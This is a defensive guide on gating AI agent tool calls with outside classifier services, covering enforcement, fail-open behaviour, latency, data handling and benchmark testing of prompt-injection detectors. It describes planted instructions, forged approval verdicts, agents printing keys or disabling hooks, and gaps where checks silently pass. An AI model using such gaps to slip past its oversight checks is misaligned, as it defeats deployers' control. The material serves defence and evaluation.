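A verdict has no effect until some software refuses to run the tool. The security supplier Arcjet writes in its guide *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, "The check is not the gate." The gate has to be outside the model. If a deployer merely instructs the model to consult a checking tool before each email and obey the answer, a model that is following planted instructions may skip the check, submit a harmless version of the email or ignore the reply. Claude Code avoids relying on the model's cooperation by starting the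 hook itself when the model requests a tool, reading the decision and blocking the call if the decision is to deny it.

The software also has to verify that the verdict came from the service. It should accept a verdict only as the direct reply to its own request, over an encrypted connection on which each side has proved its identity. The service proves its identity with its web certificate. To identify the customer, Datadog requires two secret keys with each request, one of which needs permission to request evaluations. Microsoft has Copilot Studio identify itself through the company's login system, so there is no stored secret that someone could steal.

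The deployer needs to protect the keys from the agent. Datadog's library reads them from environment variables, settings that a program inherits when it starts. An agent that can run commands in the same environment may be able to print the keys, so the deployer should run the agent's commands in a separate environment.

A verdict should also apply only to the exact call the service examined. If the inputs change afterwards, the software has to request a new verdict. Otherwise an agent could get approval for an email to a colleague and then send it to a stranger.

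Text in the agent's context cannot replace any of this. A web page might contain a false claim that a security service has scanned the next command and returned ALLOW, with a plausible reference number. The model may treat the claim as genuine, because agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions", according to Microsoft's documentation on protecting agents that run on users' computers. Even an exact copy of a real verdict is useless in the context, because the model can't verify who issued it or which action it covers. The enforcing software should never search the conversation for clearances, and a classifier has reason to treat any it finds there as a warning sign. Datadog lists claims of authority or approval to skip verification among the evasion attempts that its AI Guard detects.

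A user's real consent is evidence that an action is authorised, but it has to reach the classifier as a message that the software has verified came from the user. A sentence in a document claiming that the user agreed is not evidence of consent.

Enforcement can also limit what a deceived model can request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built an agent that responds to security alerts but cannot write commands. It chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a process, and supplies the target. Other software checks the target's format, builds the command from a template and checks the finished command.

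In a trial with 54 simulated alerts, the model once proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field. The format check would have rejected that command. Four times, the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a user account. Blocking an address was on the list of allowed actions, so the checks would have let those commands through. The system waited for manual approval throughout the trial and carried out none of the proposals. A short list of allowed actions reduces the damage a wrong choice can do but doesn't prevent wrong choices.

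Finally, the agent must not be able to switch the gate off. An agent on someone's computer usually has that person's permissions, so it may be able to edit the file that sets up the hook. Claude Code offers organisation-wide settings for this reason, and a user's own settings cannot disable the hooks defined there. Microsoft Defender protects its equivalent setting from unauthorised changes.

### When no verdict arrives

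Some calls never reach the service. Copilot Studio skips the outside check for its older "classic" agents. In Claude Code, a hook runs only for the tools and commands its author listed, so a hook written for the Bash command line does not cover a deletion made through PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read the personal settings file on the user's computer, so a hook installed only in that file does not run in them.

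Datadog's *SDK* page warns of a worse case. In three of the four programming languages the library supports, if the deployer forgets to set one variable to "true", the library returns ALLOW for every request without contacting AI Guard. The agent's code receives the same word it would get if a real check had allowed the request.

Other calls reach the service, but the answer comes too late. Copilot Studio allows one second for a reply, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens after that. The administrators' guide says the "Set error behavior" setting covers both late replies and errors. By default the agent carries on, but administrators can choose "Block the query" instead. Yet a note on the same page says the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second. Microsoft's developer guide also treats a late reply as "allow" and doesn't mention the setting. According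 to CrowdStrike's guide, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator chose.

Microsoft's two unqualified statements probably describe the default. Still, a deployer who has chosen "Block the query" should check the current documentation and then test the setting, for example with a dummy service that waits two seconds before replying. Saving the configuration confirms only that the connection works. Palo Alto Networks supplies a phrase that always triggers a block, but testing with it shows only that verdicts arrive and take effect, not what happens when they are late.

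Rare delays add up in the same way as false blocks. If 1% of calls run late, independently of each other, a session of 50 calls has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of getting every verdict on time. In the other 39% of sessions, at least one call goes ahead unchecked. In practice, late replies tend to cluster, because an overloaded service is slow for everyone at once. At the same average rate, clustering affects fewer sessions but leaves more unchecked calls in each.

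Heavy use can also stop the checks. Datadog limits each organisation to 700 requests and 14 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a minute. An agent that makes ten tool calls a minute and has both the call and the result checked uses 20 requests, so 35 such agents would reach the request limit. Long conversations could reach the token limit sooner, because each request contains the conversation so far. At 50,000 tokens per request, the token limit allows only 280 requests a minute. Beyond either limit, Datadog's ready-made integrations let calls proceed unchecked. Code that calls the library directly gets an error instead, and can be written to block the call or let it proceed.

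The deployer's code therefore needs to distinguish an approval from a failed check. Mend, another security supplier, explains in *Error handling* that its library continues after a failure by default but marks the result `execution_failed`. Arcjet's sample code for refunds tests whether the check has failed open and stops if it has. Without such a marker, a log full of approvals might mean either that the service found no problems or that it was down.

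### Failing open or failing closed

An agent fails open if it proceeds when no verdict arrives, and fails closed if it stops. Gen Digital designed Sage to fail open, so every error leads to "allow". Cursor also fails open by default when a hook crashes. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses Anthropic's own classifier rather than a third-party service, sometimes fails closed by denying a call for which the classifier produced no verdict.

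The right default when a scan fails depends more on the work than on the supplier. The open-source developer cdot65 has written two connectors to the same Palo Alto scanning service, with opposite defaults. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes one that blocks when a scan fails, and calls this more secure but less available. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes the other, which lets everything through so that infrastructure trouble doesn't interrupt a developer's work.

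That argument is reasonable when the developer can undo the agent's mistakes, but weak when the agent can send money. GitLab, a software development platform, sorts agents' tools into three categories in *Agent tool governance*: reading, writing (which includes creating and modifying) and deleting. An administrator can set each tool to run, ask or refuse. A deployer can use similar categories to decide what happens without a verdict, but would need to adjust them for writing actions that are hard to reverse. Sending an email, for example, would probably count as writing, but it is as hard to reverse as a deletion.

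| Action | If no verdict arrives | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read an internal record | Proceed and log the gap | The record may contain planted instructions, so later actions need a check |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Proceed, then check afterwards | Another program may use the bad version first |
| Fetch a page from an outside address | Hold if the address contains data from the task | The address itself can carry the data out |
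| Send an email, make a payment or publish | Hold, retry, then ask a person | The person may approve without looking closely |
| Delete records or change access rights | Stop until a verdict arrives | An urgent repair may have to wait |

By the same arithmetic, if an agent fails closed and 1% of verdicts are late, 39% of 50-call sessions will stop at least once. If the delays are independent, a single retry cuts this to about 0.5%, because the chance that both attempts are late is 1 in 10,000. A retry does little during an outage, when both attempts fail for the same reason, so the deployer also needs a queue for held actions or a person who can decide. Copilot Studio offers one setting for all tools in an environment, so a deployer who cannot accept an unchecked payment may have to choose "Block the query" for all of them or move the payment tool to another environment.

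Datadog's library waits up to ten seconds for a verdict by default, ten times as long as Copilot Studio. A longer limit means fewer missing verdicts, but during an outage a ten-second limit could add that much delay to every call before the agent stops or carries on.

### How much delay a check adds

Published check times range from a few milliseconds to many seconds, mostly because the classifiers do very different amounts of work. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes an open-source set of guard models with two modes. In the fast mode, the model processes the text once and small classifiers score the result. The developers report that this takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, on unstated hardware. In the slower mode, the model writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. Datadog says a typical AI Guard check takes under 100 milliseconds, but that the time increases as the conversation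 gets longer and that images take longer.

A remote service also has to receive the request and send back its answer. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, a paper from September, give the total time for a model with outside filters on both sides:

total = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network delay

The delays add up because each step waits for the previous one. Khatri and colleagues cite other researchers' measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, counting only computation. Ahmed and colleagues estimate the network delay of cloud services at 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the network delay for a fast remote classifier can exceed its computation time. Ahmed and colleagues' own filter runs locally and takes 37.6 milliseconds, but it checks only prompts.

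Starting the hook can also take time. In cdot65's connector, each check launches a new program. With the slower of two launch methods, a check took about 2.3 seconds, only 0.6 of them for the call to the scanning service. Preparing the code in advance saved about 1.5 seconds per check.

The slowest figures come from a test that Koutidis and colleagues published in October 2026. They placed NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around a language model, between their agent and its model. One model call checks the request for an attack, the main model answers, and a third call checks the answer. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one request in twenty took more than 27 seconds. A blocked request ended after the first call, in about half a second, so most of the delay affected harmless requests. Everything ran on one Apple M4 Max computer with a mid-sized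 model of 14 billion parameters. Faster hardware would shorten each call, but a request that passes would still need three calls in a row. The researchers consider the setup too slow for immediate decisions.

The table multiplies these figures by 200, for a session of 200 tool calls with one check each. Medians and typical values don't add up exactly, so the totals are rough.

| Check | Delay per check | Over 200 calls |
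|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, fast mode (Help Net Security) | 45–57 ms | 9–11 seconds |
| AI Guard, typical (Datadog) | under 100 ms | under 20 seconds |
| Palo Alto scanning service, call only (cdot65) | about 600 ms | 2 minutes |
| Range across guard models (Khatri and colleagues) | 4–1,430 ms | 1 second to nearly 5 minutes |
| NeMo Guardrails proxy, added delay (Koutidis and colleagues) | 13.8 seconds | 46 minutes |

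Checking tool results as well as tool calls would roughly double each total. Ten seconds would add little to a half-hour agent task, but 46 minutes would more than double its length. On Copilot Studio, slow replies matter more than the median, because any reply that takes over a second counts as missing.

### Reducing the delay

The easiest way to reduce the delay is to check fewer calls. If only 30 of the 200 calls can change, send or delete anything, checking just those at 0.6 seconds each adds 18 seconds instead of two minutes. Datadog recommends the same approach for staying within its limits. The deployer should choose which calls to check by what the tool can do, since a command line can delete files and send data under one tool name. If the agent also reads text from strangers, skipping read-only calls removes the chance to find instructions planted in their results.

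Another remedy is to run a fast filter first and send only suspicious items to a slower judge. In AI Guard, a quick classifier settles most evaluations and a large language model handles the rest. If the filter takes 50 milliseconds and sends 5% of items to a judge that takes one second, the average delay is 50 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 100 milliseconds. However, items the filter clears get no second check. When Koutidis and colleagues put a small model in front of their proxy, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but the detection rate fell from 94.5% to 58%. Sending the filter's "harmless" items to the proxy as well restored the detection rate but used more model calls than having no filter.

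A filter that can block requests but never clear them avoids this problem. Koutidis and colleagues also tried a filter of this kind, which used fixed patterns to detect disguised text. It blocked requests that matched and passed the rest to the proxy. Detection improved slightly, but the filter saved almost no time because most requests were harmless and still needed the full check. A deployer who wants both speed and detection needs a faster main check.

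The remaining option is to run the check alongside other work. The software can send the user's message to the service and the model at the same time, then hold the model's first tool call until the verdict arrives. If the model needs two seconds and the check 0.6, the check adds no delay. A check on a tool call can't start until the model has produced the call, but the software can prepare the action while the check runs. For example, it can save an email as a draft and send it only after approval, or run an internal search and withhold the result from the model until the verdict arrives. This works only while the action can still be held, so a payment that takes effect immediately has to wait for the verdict.

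The software can also reuse recent verdicts when the answer doesn't depend on the conversation. Sage stores its results so it doesn't have to look up the same package repeatedly. But reusing a verdict on whether the user authorised a payment would be dangerous, because the user may not have authorised the next payment.

### What leaves the organisation

On Copilot Studio, the supplier receives even the fields it doesn't analyse, but the deployer may have some control over storage. For example, CrowdStrike's customers can choose to log metadata instead of prompts and responses.

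Consumer products may send much less. Gen Digital says that only web addresses and package hashes leave the user's machine when Sage checks something, but Help Net Security reported that Sage sends hashes of web addresses. A full address can contain a private document link or a password-reset code, which a hash doesn't directly reveal. A deployer whose traffic includes such addresses should ask Gen Digital which account is right.

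Datadog processes every AI Guard evaluation in the United States, even for customers whose Datadog account is elsewhere. With the SDK, it records each evaluation with up to 16 recent messages and up to half a megabyte of each message, and by default it keeps indexed records for 15 days. The outside model providers involved retain nothing, according to Datadog, and the company doesn't train models on customers' data. The general API creates no such records, which reduces the data stored but leaves Datadog with nothing to use for dashboards or alerts, so the deployer has to keep its own log.

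AI Guard can also find and replace personal data. Its reply lists the replacements, so the original text has already reached Datadog. To keep the data inside the organisation, the deployer has to remove it before sending the text, while preserving what the classifier needs. If every email address becomes the same placeholder, the service can't detect that the BCC address differs from John Doe's. Giving each distinct address its own numbered placeholder would preserve the difference without revealing either address. However, the service couldn't then look up the domain, so the deployer would have to check locally whether it is approved.

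Microsoft makes each customer responsible for ensuring that an outside provider's terms meet the customer's own legal obligations. The contract should state which fields the provider receives and which it stores, the countries involved, the retention period, and any other companies that process the data. Promises about training and retention should bind those companies too. The contract should also cover who may read the logs and how quickly the provider must report a breach.

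The contract should also cover missing verdicts. A Copilot Studio customer needs to know what share of replies arrive within one second, measured from where the agent runs, so a promise about average speed is of little use. The deployer should ask what happens when its traffic exceeds the supplier's limits. It should also ask for notice before the supplier replaces the classifier, since a new model may be slower and make different mistakes. The administrator can stop further data sharing at any time by disconnecting the provider from Copilot Studio, but only the contract can oblige the supplier to delete the data it already holds.

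## Testing the service before relying on it

Before letting a service block anything, the deployer can measure how often it makes mistakes on the agent's own work. Published scores are a poor substitute because a classifier that does well on one collection of text may fail on another. The test takes some effort, mostly in collecting examples. The detection rate it measures applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the service.

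### The figure to compare services by

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless items, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-block rate at the same threshold. Suppliers and researchers often publish a single score that combines the two kinds of error.

One such score is F1:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + misses + false blocks)

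The F1 formula leaves out the harmless calls that the service correctly allowed, so the score depends on the share of test calls that are harmful. A service that catches 80% of harmful calls and blocks 2% of harmless ones has an F1 of 42% if 10 of 1,000 test calls are harmful, and 88% if 500 are.

GuardionAI ranks prompt-injection detection services by F1 in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Its own product, ModernGuard, comes first with 86.3%, but it also blocks 16.3% of harmless items. At that rate, if errors are independent, 97% of twenty-call tasks would have at least one false block. Microsoft's Prompt Shield blocks only 2.4% of harmless items, but its F1 is half ModernGuard's because it catches only 27.9% of attacks. The published rates imply that about 59% of the test items were attacks, a far higher share than most agents would encounter.

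The area under the curve (AUC) has a different weakness, because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless traffic. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports a model with an AUC of 0.80 that caught only 6% of attacks at a false-block rate of 1%. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), one classifier's AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when it was given the user's request as extra input, but its detection rate at 1% false blocks fell from 20% to 9%.

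The deployer should therefore ask for the detection rate at a false-block rate the agent's users can tolerate. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports that the company's product catches about 95 of 100 attacks at a false-block rate of 1%, and nearly 99 at 4%. The company measured this itself on 16 public test collections, so the numbers may not hold on other text. The accompanying paper, *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), criticises other evaluations for adjusting the threshold separately for each collection or not disclosing the threshold they used. A deployer has to choose a threshold before knowing what text will arrive, so in practice it can't achieve a score that depends on such adjustments.

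The acceptable false-block rate depends on the length of the agent's tasks. Researchers often report detection at a false-block rate of 1%. If errors are independent, 18% of twenty-call tasks would contain at least one false block at that rate, compared with 2% at a rate of 0.1%. Limiting false blocks to 2% of 200-call sessions would require a rate of about 0.01%, which is very hard to demonstrate. An agent that works in such long sessions needs a way to continue after a block, whatever service it uses.

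### Why published scores transfer poorly

Liu tested fifteen openly available classifiers trained to detect prompt injection, and two general language models used as judges. The test items came from three public collections. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

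For the two agent collections, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and recorded the results, which were all harmless because the data contained no attacks yet. Liu then added attacks to the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled a result as an attack if it differed from the clean one.

The table gives results for six detectors. The false-block figures use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its results. The detection rates use the threshold that gives 1% false blocks on the same collection.

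| Detector | False blocks, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
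| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Someone choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were practically unrelated. Even the rankings on the two agent collections were only weakly related, as Prismor and Sheltron show.

Training data explains part of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool result. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine is a small number, but training on the attacks' wording does not appear to have helped. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent collections, had none of these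 attacks in the training sources that Liu checked. Its developers trained it on other instructions planted in documents and tool results, so the form of the training text seems to matter more than the particular attacks.

The false-block rates were more consistent, in that detectors that flagged many harmless results in AgentDojo generally did so in τ-bench too. However, a detector's false-block rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a result whose entire message was that a password had been updated.

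Both agent collections are simulations, and Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used to measure the result, which makes the detectors look better than they are. A deployer can expect somewhat lower detection rates, even against attackers who don't adapt.

Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner that runs the ProtectAI v2 classifier. On a public collection of ordinary injection prompts, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false-block rate, more than any of their own models. On another collection, whose harmless half deliberately imitated the wording of attacks, it caught 0.3% at the same false-block rate and none at 1%.

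The researchers' own models also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. One of them, based on the language model DeBERTa, caught 74% of attacks at a 1% false-block rate when the test prompts came from the same collections as its training data. On the ordinary injection prompts, which came from elsewhere, it caught 10%. The familiar test had only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure a 1% rate, because a single false block would be 2.5%. The model was also trained on only 694 prompts, so a commercial classifier may do better on new text. The drop is still a strong reason to test a service on data its supplier has never had.

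The same problem affects guard models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts that Young created for the study. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

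With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small compared with Qwen3Guard's fall. But some of the fall may come from how Young labeled the prompts. In one new prompt, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. Young counts it as an attack, but an honest vendor might well ask the same thing. Qwen3Guard's developers may also have trained it on some of the public prompts, but Young could not establish whether they did.

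Two of the guards sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its replies and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some answers contained material the guard should have blocked, such as a script for manipulating someone. Young found these cases by searching automatically for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. Because such an answer gives no verdict, the code connecting the guard to the agent should accept only the exact values it expects, treat anything else as a failed check, and never pass that text on to the agent.

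Published false-block rates depend just as heavily on the harmless items in the test. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with three others on 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, a tenth of which were role-play requests. Llama Guard 4 blocked 0.1% of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 0.6%, GuardrailAgent 1.6% and OpenAI's Moderation service 2.2%. In Liu's test, what appears to be the same version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. The two studies may have read its scores differently, but a low false-block rate on harmless prompts clearly doesn't guarantee a low rate on tool results.

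Independent figures for commercial verdict services are scarce. Liu excluded closed services. Young also excluded them, because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Suppliers publish their own comparisons, in which their products tend to come first. GuardionAI ranks its own product first, Alice reports that its detector has the highest F1 of six, with a false-block rate of 5.4%, and Constellation Network places Gate AI ahead of its published competitors. These results may be accurate, but each company chose its own test. Researchers such as Caldwell and Jing, with their colleagues, have tested verdicts on tool calls, but they used general language models and open guards, so their results don't show how well a particular supplier's product would perform.

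### Listing the harmful actions

The deployer's own test begins with the agent's tools. For each tool, the deployer writes down the worst things it could do and the verdict each should receive. Suppose the agent reads an invoice mailbox, searches a knowledge base, updates supplier records and sends email. The list might include:

- emailing customer data to an address outside the organisation;
- changing a supplier's bank details because an incoming invoice asks for it;
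- searching the knowledge base for salaries or passwords during an invoice task;
- deleting a record when the user only asked for a correction.

General collections of harmful prompts contain few cases like a fraudulent change of bank details, and a high score on requests for malware would not show that the service recognises one.

The list also needs rules for borderline cases, such as whether the agent may send an invoice to a customer's outside accountant. Two people should label a sample of items separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on. Caldwell and colleagues found that some disagreement is normal, and the deployer may want to give disputed items the verdict "ask".

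### Collecting three sets of items

The first set consists of real tool calls and results from the agent's ordinary traffic, with the context the service would receive in use. It should include rare but legitimate work, such as the end-of-year accounts or a bulk deletion that a manager has approved. Someone has to check the set for real attacks, because if one goes unnoticed and the service blocks it, the correct block will be counted as a false alarm. If the agent is new and has no logs, the deployer can instead use Liu's method, which is to write out the correct tool calls for typical tasks and run them on a copy of the system that contains only trusted data.

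The deployer can use the same copy to build the attack set by planting instructions wherever a stranger could write, such as the body of an invoice, a product name or a calendar entry, and running the calls again. Many results will still contain no attack. Comparing each result with its clean version shows which ones do more reliably than searching for the planted text, because tools may change line breaks or split the text up.

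The test should include planted instructions with different aims. In BIPIA, some attacks ask for a harmful action, some alter the answer to the user's question, and some ask the model to do an unrelated task. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, no detector or judge in Liu's study caught more than 39% of the unrelated tasks, and most caught 20% or less. An unrelated task may do no damage in an invoice agent, so the deployer can leave such attacks out of the headline figure, but the test should still include them.

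If the service also judges tool calls, the deployer needs to test those as well as tool results. The deployer writes each action on the list as the agent would request it, together with the conversation that led up to it. A change of bank details needs at least two versions, one in which the user asked for it and one in which the request appeared only in an invoice. Without the first version, a service that blocks every change of bank details would look perfect. A few cases should contain no attacker, only an agent that goes further than its instructions.

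The remaining set consists of harmless text that resembles an attack. Security documentation quotes malicious commands, a support ticket may quote a phishing email, and a colleague may write "ignore my previous message". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly those worded like instructions, such as technical documentation of system commands. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails on several platforms commonly misclassified harmless requests to review code. An agent for programmers or security staff will process such text every day, while one that handles hotel bookings rarely will. The deployer should report the false-block rate on this set separately, because combining these results with those from ordinary traffic would hide or exaggerate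 the problem, depending on the proportions.

The deployer should check that the contract allows test attacks before sending any. The terms that kept Young from testing commercial services may apply to customers too. The test data should contain invented names, accounts and keys, because the supplier receives it.

The test items should pass through the same connection that the agent will use, because small differences in format can change the result. One of Liu's detectors accepts a label for the source of each text. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless τ-bench results when they were labelled "tool result" and 85.6% when they were labelled "other". Young tested five guards with seven versions of the instructions for giving a verdict. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within about one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A supplier's demo page may use different settings from the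 API, so trying the service there doesn't replace testing it through the API.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

A threshold tested on the same items used to choose it looks better than it is, because it fits the quirks of those items. The deployer should split each set into two parts, choose the threshold on one, and use the other to measure it only after the choice is final. If the deployer changes the threshold after seeing the result, the second part has become tuning data, and the next measurement needs new items.

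A random split isn't enough when many items are near-copies of each other. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) took both the attacks and the harmless text in the test from sources that weren't used in training. Narendra also kept a source only if at most 5% of its items shared a run of 13 words with the other sources, and at most 5% closely paraphrased them. A deployer can do something similar by keeping all rewordings of an attack in the same part of the split, and doing the same with all traffic from a given customer or project. Choosing the threshold on older traffic and measuring on newer traffic is better still, since the service will be used that way.

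To choose the threshold, the deployer sorts the harmless items in the tuning part by score. With 3,000 of them and a false-block limit of 0.1%, the threshold can go just below the third-highest score, which leaves three false blocks. The share of attacks in the tuning part that score above the threshold is the provisional detection rate. The rate to rely on is the one measured at the same threshold on the untouched part.

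Some products, such as Sage and the services on Copilot Studio, do not give the deployer a score. The deployer can instead run the tuning items at each available setting and pick the one with the highest detection rate among those with a tolerable number of false blocks. If every setting produces too many false blocks, the service is unsuitable for blocking, though its verdicts might still be useful as alerts.

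A judge built on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same item. Submitting a hundred items five times each shows how often this happens. Items whose verdict changes are close to the service's limit. An agent that repeats a blocked call might eventually get it through.

### How many items the test needs

A service that catches every attack in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large. A service that catches all 300 attacks in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of about 1%. Similarly, showing that the false-block rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items with none blocked.

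The limit rises quickly once errors appear. The table gives the highest true error rate that is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence.

| Errors in the test | 300 items | 1,000 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

In the test by Chang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless prompts (0.1%), so its true rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.5%. Prompt Guard wrongly blocked six. That difference could be due to chance, so the study does not settle which of the two blocks fewer harmless prompts.

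These limits make a strict false-block target hard to confirm. Suppose the deployer sets the threshold just above the highest score among 3,000 harmless items and then tests 3,000 new ones of the same kind. The highest score of all 6,000 is equally likely to be in either set, so there is a 50% chance that at least one new item will be falsely blocked. The deployer can either raise the threshold further and catch fewer harmful items, or accept a weaker claim about the false-block rate.

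Harmless items are easy to collect. Fifteen sessions of 200 calls each provide 3,000, but calls from the same session resemble each other, so they are less informative than 3,000 unrelated ones. A few calls from each of several hundred sessions make a better sample. Attacks can also be repetitive. Liu's 584 attacked results from τ-bench contain only 62 different attack texts, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 584 different texts would be. If a deployer writes ten attacks and has a language model reword each of them thirty times, the test still covers only ten attack ideas.

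Measuring detection rates takes fewer items, because no deployer should expect them to be close to 100%. If the service catches 240 of 300 attacks, its true detection rate on such attacks is probably between 75% and 84%, which is precise enough for most decisions. The rates for individual harmful actions are much less certain. If the 300 attacks are split evenly among ten actions, each action gets 30, and a service that misses none of those 30 could still have a miss rate of about 10%. A deployer who worries most about changed bank details should write more attacks of that kind and fewer of the others.

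Comparing two services takes fewer test items if both receive the same ones, because only the items on which they disagree matter. If one service catches 15 attacks that the other misses, and misses 5 that the other catches, it is probably better on attacks like these, because two equally good services would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. The comparison is fair only if both have about the same false-block rate.

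### Monitor-only running

The test sets can't contain everything the agent will meet, so the next step is to connect the service to the live agent in monitor-only mode. If the service has no such mode, the deployer's code can record each verdict and run the tool regardless.

Someone should review every would-be block and mark it as right or wrong. The deployer can then count the tasks a false block would have stopped, which is more useful to the agent's users than the rate of false blocks per call. A task with five would-be blocks counts once, because in blocking mode the agent might never have got past the first.

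A deployer learns little about what the service misses by running it in monitor-only mode. Attacks may be so rare that none occurs in a month, and nobody reviews the calls the service allowed. Reading a random sample of allowed calls may turn up an overstepping agent, but probably not a rare attack. The deployer can add test attacks by sending planted documents through the live connection to a test account with no access to anything valuable.

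In monitor-only mode the service doesn't protect anyone, so the agent should have only the permissions it would have without the service. The trial should last long enough to collect a few thousand calls and to include the busy or unusual days when false blocks would do the most harm. After that, the deployer can turn on blocking for the tools where the results were good and leave the others in monitor-only mode.

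### Testing again after a change

An update can make a classifier much better or much worse for a particular agent, and the version number doesn't indicate which. In Liu's tests of two versions of ProtectAI's detector, the older one flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results and would have stopped 12.4% of tasks. The newer one flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1%. Meta's Prompt Guard improved. Its first version flagged 31.9% of the same results, while the larger model of the second version flagged 0.6%. Detection at a false-block rate of 1% rose from 9.5% to 69.4%.

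Some services change without a new version. GuardrailAgent, a research system, regularly searches the web for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and adds them to its records. It also stores prompts that pass its first check but lead to answers that a later check flags. In its developers' own tests, it detected 3% of jailbreaks when its records were empty and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. A commercial service that learns in a similar way would differ from month to month. Its false-block rate could also change, since harmless prompts might resemble stored attacks.

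If the service stores the attacks it receives, it may recognise them in later tests and score higher without being any better at detecting new ones. The deployer should hold back part of the attack set and write some new attacks for each round.

A few hundred fixed items, run automatically each day, can show that something has changed. Running the full test every week would be excessive, but it is due when the daily verdicts clearly shift, when the supplier announces an update, or when the deployer adds a tool, changes the format of a tool's results or starts sending different context. If the new version does worse, the deployer can return to monitor-only mode or, where the supplier allows it, to the old version.

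### Questions for the supplier

A supplier's answers can't replace the test, but they can rule out a product before the deployer spends time on it.

- What is the detection rate at a false-block rate of 0.1%, and on what material? A good answer gives separate figures for prompts, tool calls and tool results, with the threshold, the number of items and the name of whoever ran the test. An F1 score or an "accuracy" of 99% doesn't answer the question.
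- Which public collections did the developers use for training? The supplier should be able to name them and give results on whole sources that it held back. If it can't disclose its training data, its scores on public collections deserve little weight.
- How often does the service block harmless security documentation, code reviews and quoted attacks? The answer should contain a false-block rate for such text alone and some examples of the mistakes.
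- May customers attack the service in a test, and may they publish the results? The deployer needs written permission, a test account, and a promise that the supplier won't train on the test items.
- How will a customer know that the classifier has changed? Besides the advance notice promised in the contract, a good answer offers a version number in every reply and a period in which both versions are available. The supplier should also disclose whether the service learns from traffic between updates.
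- What does the service return when its model produces something other than a verdict? It should be an error that the deployer's code can recognise, never an "allow".

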